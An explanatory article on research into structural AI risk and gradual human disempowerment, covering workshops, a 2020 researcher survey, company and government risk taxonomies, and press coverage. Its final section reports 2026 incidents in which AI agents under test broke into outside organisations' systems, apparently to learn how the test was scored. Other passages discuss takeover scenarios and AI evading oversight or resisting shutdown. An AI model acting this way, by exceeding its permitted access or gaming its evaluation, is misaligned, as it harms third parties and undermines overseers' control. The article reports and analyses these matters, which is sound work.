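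They also thought researchers lacked the mathematics to describe how a group relates to its members. Game theory describes agents on the same level, such as two companies bargaining over a price, but is much less useful for the relationship between a company and the people who make it up. A company and one of its teams can compete for an employee's loyalty, and a movement can turn its followers into cultists who no longer think for themselves. ACS wanted a "vertical game theory" for such cases, which it called hierarchical agency. The 2025 paper addresses a similar question without the mathematics, namely whether large institutions will go on serving the people inside them.

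ACS named Critch and Krueger's work on many humans and many AI systems as some of the closest to its own. Its approach had less support in the rest of the alignment field. One commenter on the announcement said the reigning orthodoxy was that the boundary between developers and a single AI system is far more difficult and lethal than all the others. If that is true, the other boundaries can wait, because nobody will survive to deal with them unless this one is handled first. This opinion probably did as much as any lack of contact to keep the two technical groups apart, because a researcher who holds it has no reason to learn about alliances or tragedies of the commons.

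### The post-AGI workshops

In July 2025 Kulveit, Ammann, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who all worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, held a workshop on what could happen to society after the arrival of AGI. They timed it to coincide with the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest conferences in the field, which had also accepted a version of their paper as a poster. The acceptance shows that machine learning reviewers found the argument worth presenting, though one poster among thousands of papers does not show that many of their colleagues took up the subject.

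The workshop's 13 speakers came from universities, companies, think tanks and charities, according to the programme in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*. Joe Carlsmith of the funder Open Philanthropy opened with a talk called "Can Goodness Compete?", about whether anyone can keep up with agents that use all their resources to copy themselves as fast as possible. Schaeffer (2025), in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, recorded two kinds of competitive disadvantage from this talk. Making an AI system aligned may take longer or cost more. Values can also be a disadvantage in themselves, since a company that refuses to do certain things has fewer ways to win, even if its AI systems are perfectly aligned. Critch and Christiano had argued in 2021 about how large this second disadvantage is.

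Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, presented historical research he had done with Dafoe. They argued that technological competition sometimes pushes states to treat their own citizens worse. Liam Patell, of the Oxford governance centre that Dafoe used to direct, answered him using evolutionary game theory. He argued that competition can settle into an equilibrium that preserves citizens' welfare under some conditions, such as when only two states compete. Both could be right, because historical cases in which competition hurt citizens do not prove that it must, and a result for two states may not hold for more.

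Zwetsloot and Dafoe had hoped for exchanges like this one, but most talks lasted under ten minutes and many were proposals. Tianyi Alex Qiu of Peking University did present data on how text from language models influences what people write and can lock in particular beliefs. *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* says that the organisers wished they had pressed speakers for more precise hypotheses, and describes the best plan anyone had as "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". Duvenaud worried that the event might mislead outsiders into thinking that experts had the problem under control.

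The organisers planned a second workshop for December 2025 in San Diego, and asked participants to assume that people will be able to control or align advanced AI. This assumption set aside Christiano's objection that the disasters in Critch's stories were really failures of alignment. The draft programme in *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* lists the economist Anton Korinek on the economics of transformative AI, Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind on resisting disempowerment, and Kasirzadeh on human power after AGI.

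*Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* announced Christiano, Critch and Krueger as speakers for the third workshop, in Berkeley in May 2026. Christiano's talk was titled "A typical, reasonably-good future", and Krueger's was about how to pause AGI development. The programme also included Michael Muthukrishna, who studies cultural evolution. Kulveit and colleagues had drawn on that field to explain how culture might stop depending on people.

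### How many social scientists joined

The three programmes list 31 different speakers. MacInnes, Korinek and Muthukrishna come from academic social science, and Kirthana Singh Khurana, who compared the control of corporations with the control of AI, comes from a law school. Several others work on policy outside universities. None of the 31 speakers is listed as a historian, although the organisers had asked for historians and found historical comparisons among the most useful parts of the first workshop.

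The numbers are small, and the organisers chose the speakers, so the programmes are better evidence of whom the organisers knew and could attract than of social science as a whole. Two of the programmes are advance announcements, so some of the listed speakers may have dropped out. Still, if the organisers had known many political scientists and historians working on the subject, they would presumably have invited more than one or two of them.

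Economists did more than other social scientists, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe had already named economics as a partial exception in 2019. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz had published their paper on worker-replacing technology by then. By 2025, people who worried about existential risk had begun to read it and invite one of its authors to speak. Economists also wrote new papers, such as Carvalho's on the political and economic risks of AI and an MIT paper modeling how AI affects shared knowledge. In law, Kolt used the common law of agency to study AI agents.

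By 2026, the 2019 request had drawn some response from economists, less from political scientists, and hardly any visible response from historians. Collaboration with technical experts was perhaps the most successful part, because the two sides could now debate each other directly.

### Whether the two technical groups met

In his 2021 post, Critch could point to one clear overlap between his two groups, a paper called *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that Dafoe had written with DeepMind researchers who specialised in multi-agent learning. Critch singled out one of them, Joel Leibo, who was not on the company's safety team. He also mentioned that he had only recently come across the idea of a "field", a social arena whose structure sociologists use to explain what people do. The idea is close to his own concept, so his late discovery of it suggests that the disciplines were far apart.

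Four years later Leibo, Kulveit and Gavenčiak all co-wrote *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. Shallow Review's *Aligning what?*, part of a survey of AI safety research, lists Kulveit's work on hierarchical agency in the same research agenda as a paper on collective intelligence that Leibo co-wrote. Specialists in multi-agent systems were also appearing at general alignment events. Vincent Conitzer spoke at the London Alignment Workshop in March 2026. He is a leading researcher in computational social choice, one of the subjects Critch had wanted newcomers to study.

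By 2026, the two groups therefore overlapped only slightly. Shallow Review estimates that the whole agenda employs the equivalent of 5 to 10 people full time. The estimate is rough, and the agenda covers only part of the relevant work. It leaves out RAND, for instance, where Moon and Boudreaux applied social choice theory to the loss of human control. Even if the true figure were several times higher, it would be far smaller than the number of people who train and study multi-agent systems for other reasons. Critch had hoped to draw on that larger group, but most of its members still have no connection with the subject.

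### The end of the Oxford institute and the move to companies

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute housed both Dafoe's governance centre and Kulveit's early work. The university's philosophy faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and the institute closed in April 2024. By then the people most involved with structural risk had left. The governance centre had become independent in 2021, Dafoe had joined DeepMind, and Kulveit was in Prague. The hiring freeze, which gave people a reason to build organisations elsewhere, probably affected this line of research more than the closure did.

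The work continued but was no longer based at a single institution. The governance centre concentrated on policy questions, including Williams and Freund's analysis of Anthropic's pause pledge, while ACS worked on theory. Dafoe's move brought the idea into a leading AI company. He co-wrote the 2025 safety paper in which Google DeepMind counts structural risk among the main kinds of risk. He also continued his academic research, as MacInnes's talk shows.

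Working inside a company can give researchers access to data that outsiders can't get. Only Anthropic could have supplied the 1.5 million private conversations that Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed. It also creates a conflict of interest, since a theory that blames competition for dangerous decisions is convenient for the companies that make those decisions. This conflict dates back to at least 2019, when Zwetsloot and Dafoe thanked OpenAI and the Oxford institute for institutional support, but a larger share of the research now depends on companies' staff or data.

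Funders concerned with existential risk provided most of the money for the independent groups. The grant to PIBBSS was for alignment research in general. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute, a charity, invited proposals for reducing the concentration of power through AI, a topic close to structural risk but focused more on who ends up in charge. Researchers who wanted to study incentives and institutions could find funding, though often by describing their work as something else.

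### Similar work under other names

Few of these people used the phrase "structural risk". Clarke, Whittlestone and Kilian adopted it from Zwetsloot and Dafoe and tried to define it better, and Krueger used it as a general term for most existential risk from AI. The announcement of ACS does not contain the phrase. Kulveit and Gavenčiak wrote instead about ecosystems of AI services and about "molochs", patterns that emerge from many interacting systems and begin to pursue their own goals. They compared molochs to Christiano's influence-seeking patterns.

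The term "disempowerment" spread faster after 2025. Sharma, McCain and colleagues applied it more narrowly, to individual conversations, and Gabriel used it in the title of his talk. It spread partly because Douglas and Duvenaud worked on both the 2025 paper and the Anthropic study. Moon and Boudreaux, who did not work on the 2025 paper, preferred to write about the erosion of human agency.

Others did closely related research but had no interest in either label. Korinek and Stiglitz studied wages and inequality, Khurana was interested in how the law keeps corporations from harming the public, and researchers in multi-agent learning often just want their systems to cooperate. A list of only those who wrote about structural risk by name would leave out most of the relevant economics and nearly all of the multi-agent research, but including everyone who studies competition or automation would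 add thousands of people who have never considered whether humanity could lose control.

The change of names also hid how old some of the questions were. After the first workshop, Duvenaud spoke of the need to "begin building a new field of research", six years after Zwetsloot and Dafoe had asked for much the same mixture of disciplines. At that workshop, MacInnes and Dafoe had presented their work as a history of "welfare erosion". They examined how competition leads governments to do things that harm their own people, one of the questions the *Lawfare* article raised in 2019.

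## Attention from researchers, developers, governments and the press

In August 2020, less than eighteen months after Christiano published *What failure looks like*, three researchers asked people working on AI safety to estimate the likelihood of each of its two scenarios. Their survey is the best early evidence of how the field ranked slow failures against the older idea of a sudden takeover.

### The 2020 survey of AI safety researchers

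Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, reported the results the following June. They had written to 135 researchers, some independent and others at organisations such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Berkeley centre where Critch worked, and 75 replied. Each respondent was to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and then give probabilities for five scenarios and an "other" option:

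- **Superintelligence:** a single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- **Part II of Christiano's story:** developers accidentally train many systems to seek influence, and these fail catastrophically once they are capable enough.
- **Part I of Christiano's story:** systems pursue easily measured goals, and people permanently lose some influence over the future.
- **War:** people fight a catastrophic war that would not have been catastrophic without AI.
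- **Misuse:** someone deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe.

The median answer for each of the five was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "other" it was 20%. Part I's median was therefore close to that of the superintelligence scenario, although researchers had studied superintelligence far more. Sixty-nine percent of respondents said they now thought the superintelligence scenario less likely than when they entered the field. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett warned that these respondents may still have believed in a fast takeoff and only come to think that something else would happen first.

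Respondents disagreed widely, even though the medians were similar. While 96% of them gave at least one scenario a probability of 10% or less, every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. Respondents also had little confidence in their estimates, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die).

The survey had no separate category for structural risk. The closest scenario was Part I, which Clarke, Carlier and Schuett grouped with the superintelligence scenario and Part II as stories about misaligned AI taking control. The median respondent gave the three together 50%. War is also partly structural, and the survey referred respondents to Dafoe's 2018 agenda for that scenario. Critch's production web was not an option because he published it seven months later, so anyone who already expected something similar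 would have had to choose "other". Some respondents explained their other scenarios, most of which had not been described publicly before.

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* defined a catastrophe "due to AI" very broadly, to cover any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy pointed out that this included a nuclear war in 2050 that an aligned AI would have prevented if somebody had built one. The survey's designers agreed that they should have been clearer, admitted that the scenarios overlapped, and advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt".

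The people surveyed had also chosen to work on dangers from AI, so their answers are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* (2021), by Scott Alexander, gives some figures from the unpublished full version. The median respondent put the overall chance of an AI catastrophe at about 10%, and answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%. Someone who gave the median answer to both questions would have put the chance of Part I at about 1%. Alexander also noticed that people who worked on policy worried slightly more about war and misuse, while those who worked on technology worried slightly more about systems that optimise for the wrong thing.

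### Google DeepMind's four areas of risk

By 2025 a leading AI company had given structural risk a place in its official account of what could go wrong. The first author of Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which came out in April of that year, was Rohin Shah, who had summarised Critch's and Christiano's stories for his newsletter in 2021. He, Dafoe and their co-authors divided severe harms into four areas:

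- **Misuse:** a user tells the system to do harm, against the developer's wishes.
- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend.
- **Mistakes:** the system does harm without knowing that it will, as when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line that needed maintenance.
- **Structural risks:** harm comes from the way several people, organisations or AI systems interact, and no single one of them is at fault.

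The definition of structural risks extends Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test from people to machines by also excluding harms that better alignment or safety controls in one system would have prevented. According to a footnote, most failures involving many people and many AI systems, which Critch and Krueger called the multi/multi case, are structural risks.

The rest of the paper focuses on misuse and misalignment. Shah and his co-authors set structural risks aside because the category is much bigger, each risk may need its own remedy, and a developer can do much less when that remedy is a new norm or institution. They also set mistakes aside, because ordinary testing already makes severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely and they expected it to work about as well for AI.

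According to the paper, some technical work would help indirectly. A government might want to require that AI systems treat customers fairly, for example, but such a rule is useless if no developer knows how to train a system to follow a vague standard. The paper also warns of a race to the bottom on safety and aims to help the industry agree on common practices.

These are good reasons for leaving structural risks out of an engineering paper, but weaker ones for Google to leave the subject to others, since it is one of the competitors whose behaviour creates the pressure. Google cannot set norms for the whole industry by itself, but it can support or oppose them, and governments listen to it.

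Since then, companies have mostly studied the part of the problem they can observe in their own products. Anthropic measured disempowerment in conversations with Claude, and Google DeepMind studied harmful manipulation. *AI Is A Medium And It Will Change Us*, a newsletter essay about both studies, reports that DeepMind found a language model can change people's beliefs and behaviour under certain conditions. A company can retrain an assistant that it finds flatters or manipulates people, but it has no comparable way to fix a labour market.

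OpenAI came closer to the institutional question in a policy paper. According to another essay in the same newsletter, *A Rational Optimist View Of Preventing Agency Decay*, the company warned that AI could concentrate wealth and power and undermine democratic values, and wanted workers to have a voice in how AI is deployed. Critics had made the same warning for years, and the essay's main interest is that a company building the technology felt it had to repeat it.

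### Systemic risks in the International AI Safety Reports

Governments encountered these ideas mainly through a series of scientific reports that they commissioned at a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the series, and more than 30 countries nominate experts to comment on drafts. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in February. It sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which result from the widespread deployment of very capable AI across society and the economy. The first two roughly match the 2018 categories of misuse and accidents.

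A systemic risk in this sense need not be structural. If a chatbot gave millions of people the same bad medical advice, the harm would come from widespread deployment, but one company could end it by correcting the model. A race between two laboratories could pose a structural risk before either had deployed anything.

#### Six systemic risks in 2024, two in 2026

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) had sections on six systemic risks: labour markets, the global AI divide, market concentration and single points of failure, the environment, privacy, and copyright. The 2026 edition has sections on only two, labour markets and human autonomy.

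Bengio and his colleagues narrowed the whole report to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new United Nations panel, so the removal of subjects such as copyright does not necessarily mean that governments had lost interest in them. The section on labour markets now covers the gap between rich and poor countries in a few sentences. The loss of a separate section on market concentration matters more for structural risk, because dependence on a few companies and models is one of the ways a small fault could spread through a whole economy. The new section on autonomy is closer to gradual disempowerment than anything in the 2024 list.

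#### Labour markets

Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could perform or assist with tasks in around 60% of jobs in advanced economies and around 40% in emerging economies. So far, AI has hardly affected total employment. Studies in Denmark and the United States found no link between overall employment and an occupation's use of or exposure to AI.

The effects on particular groups are easier to see. Four months after the release of ChatGPT, writing jobs on one freelance platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. Demand for freelance machine-learning programmers rose by 24%. Several studies found that employment had fallen since late 2022 among young workers in the most exposed occupations, while employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or rose. That pattern has continued. In August 2026 the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen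 estimated that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed American jobs was 19% below that of their peers, though they found no widespread displacement.

Bengio and colleagues trace much of the disagreement among economists to two questions: whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people, and whether it will create enough new kinds of work. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on the answers to the same questions. But Bengio and colleagues' section on labour markets covers wages, employment and inequality, and not whether workers would lose political influence once employers no longer needed them. A minister who read only that section would probably think of retraining and might overlook the question of who controls the police.

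#### Human autonomy

The section on autonomy treats it as a person's capacity to set goals that reflect her own values and to act on them. This is close to what Sharma and colleagues measured, and Bengio and colleagues collected several experiments on how AI might weaken it:

- After several months of working with AI, clinicians were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it.
- In a trial with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions if the correction took extra effort, or if they had a favourable opinion of AI.
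- People who wrote with a chatbot's help moved towards the opinions it suggested, in their own views as well as in the text.

They also cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of an acute crisis such as psychosis or mania. That is roughly 490,000 people a week. ChatGPT did not necessarily cause these crises, since people who are already unwell may use it more.

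Most of this evidence concerns one person and one system, but Bengio and colleagues write that many small losses of autonomy could accumulate across the economy and politics until they pass some threshold, much as Kasirzadeh argued. They call such possibilities "highly speculative" and say that nobody has good methods for detecting them. They considered only evidence published before December 2025, so they could not use Anthropic's study of conversations with Claude.

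#### Where gradual disempowerment appears

Governments were getting advice from people who knew the arguments well. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, were in the 2026 report's writing group, along with Kasirzadeh. Tom Davidson, who had criticised the paper, was also in the group. Christiano had been a senior adviser on the interim report before he joined the US government's AI Safety Institute.

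Little of it reached the main text. The section on loss of control covers what Bengio and colleagues call active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control by evading oversight or resisting shutdown. Only a footnote mentions passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for important decisions until they no longer control the outcome. The footnote refers readers to the pages on autonomy, which mostly discuss chatbots, critical thinking and loneliness.

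Bengio and colleagues give competition more space, as a reason why other risks are hard to manage. They discuss the pressure to cut testing and safeguards among market failures, in a chapter on risk management, and do not list it as a separate risk. This seems consistent with Clarke and Whittlestone's earlier view that structure is a way of looking at any risk, but a reader who checks the list of risks for the effects of competition would not find them.

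#### The EU's legal term

The European Union's AI Act also uses the term "systemic risk", but there it means a risk that comes from the capabilities of the most powerful general-purpose models and can have serious effects across the EU's market or society. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer must then test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The accompanying code of practice lists four risks for developers to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

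Three invented cases show how far the vocabularies differ:

| Case | Google DeepMind's paper | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A terrorist uses a leading model to design a virus | Misuse | Malicious use | Systemic risk |
| AI agents escape from a test and attack an outside company | Misalignment, or a mistake if they did not know they were doing harm | Malfunction | Systemic risk, if the model is powerful enough |
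| Thousands of firms stop hiring junior staff because their rivals have | Structural risk, if the harm is severe enough | Systemic risk | Probably not a systemic risk |

The EU places duties on the developers of particular models, which suits the first two cases much better than the third. The firms in the third case might use dozens of different models, some too small to meet the legal threshold, and no developer could bring back the jobs by making its own model safer. Europe's regulation of systemic risk therefore does not necessarily cover structural risk.

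### News coverage from 2025 to 2026

Specialist writers covered the gradual disempowerment argument quickly. The Decoder's *Study warns* summarised the paper by 6 February 2025, including its distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment and its proposed remedies. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, written for readers who already followed AI closely, praised the paper around the same time and warned that "gradual" meant only slower than in the usual takeover story.

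In 2026, related worries reached larger audiences, usually without the theory. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Ezra Klein on a *New York Times* podcast that AI "is a medium and it will change us". He described asking Claude to help him understand a colleague he was annoyed with, and said this made the difficult conversation that followed go better. His example shows why people would choose to rely on AI in this way, and why they might be right to.

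In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of American adults, about half thought AI would make people worse at thinking creatively, and about half thought it would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. These concerns overlap with the autonomy section of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but the answers don't show that respondents had considered whether governments might stop needing their citizens.

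#### Horvitz and West's editorial in *Science*

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL published an editorial in *Science* in 2026 about people's shrinking ability to understand AI. They argued that people may have only a short time in which they can still keep AI intelligible, according to Pettersen's blog post *When the Creation Becomes Opaque* (2026). Horvitz had written about cooperative AI with Dafoe and others in *Nature* in 2021.

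Báo Gia Lai's *Cảnh báo AI đang tiến hóa vượt ngoài tầm hiểu biết*, a report in a Vietnamese provincial newspaper, lists the three trends that worried them:

- AI systems increasingly design and improve other AI systems, in ways that people struggle to follow.
- Many AI systems interact with each other, and their communication may drift away from human language.
- AI systems learn from online interactions what people fear, what makes them insecure and how much they want recognition.

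Horvitz and West thought the greatest danger was people's declining understanding of AI, rather than its growing power. They feared for personal autonomy, democratic decisions and trust in institutions. Their argument supports one step in the case for gradual disempowerment, because people will find it hard to correct a system they cannot understand. It doesn't depend on the claim that institutions serve people because institutions need people. A society could understand its AI well and still have no use for most workers.

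#### CBS News and the hammer factory

In October 2026 CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest* explained gradual disempowerment to a general audience using the example of an imagined hammer company. A rival buys robots that make hammers faster and more cheaply, customers care only about the price, and the owner has to dismiss employees whose families she has known for years. If this happens in every company, people stop practising the skills they would need to supervise the machines.

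The story gets the role of competition right, but it makes the result look more certain than it is. CBS News also reports Kulveit's comparison with oil states without mentioning that political scientists disagree about oil's effect on democracy. As a remedy, Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, proposed "strategic friction", which means requiring a person to take part at certain steps. A company that adds such steps will be slower than its rivals if they don't do the same, which is the problem the hammer maker faced.

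The headline is an editor's guess about what readers know, so it is weak evidence of public ignorance. Jay Chooi, who runs a company that tracks the abilities of robots, made the same guess in the article, saying that many people were talking about rogue AI hacking into data centres but few had realised AI could take over just by automating everything as its makers intend.

### The hacking incidents of summer 2026

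Chooi could point to recent events. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, Mitchell's employer, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently mostly to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. News agencies and business magazines covered these events for weeks, and in September a US senator opened an inquiry into OpenAI.

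This coverage was mostly about accidents in the 2018 sense of the word. The agents did something their developers had not intended, and their reported motive resembled the imaginary cleaning robot's reward hacking. These were malfunctions in the terms of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and they raised concerns about active loss of control. Reports of them did not explain why a government might stop listening to its citizens.

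The hacks may also have had structural causes. Someone who took Zwetsloot and Dafoe's view would ask why companies were testing such capable agents behind such weak barriers, and whether they would have taken more time if their rivals had. Reporters asked about competition when they covered the pauses in training that followed. But a break-in has a date, a victim and a company that has to explain itself, so it is much easier to report and investigate than a slow change that thousands of organisations cause together. Boudreaux made a similar point when he told RAND that there might be no clear, dramatic moment when humans lose agency.

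An OpenAI employee, speaking in a personal capacity, complained about this imbalance in a lecture at Harvard that autumn, later adapted as *The Silent Consensus*. AI systems had just found serious vulnerabilities in the basic software of the internet, and the lecture began with the rush to disclose them. The speaker expected a series of such emergencies and thought governments would make most of their AI policy during them. Even if governments responded sensibly to each one, they could still end up in a future nobody would have chosen.

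The "silent consensus" of the title is the belief that people will inevitably give up their primacy over world affairs to machines, which the speaker thinks is common but seldom stated. The speaker rejects this belief but admits that a convincing alternative is hard to describe. The claim that the belief is common rests on impressions, as does Critch's estimate of how many AI developers are successionists. The speaker and Critch also describe different attitudes. Critch's successionists accept that machines will replace humanity, whereas many of the people the lecture describes dislike the prospect of losing control but see no way to prevent it. A survey could find out how many developers hold each view if it asked about the two separately.
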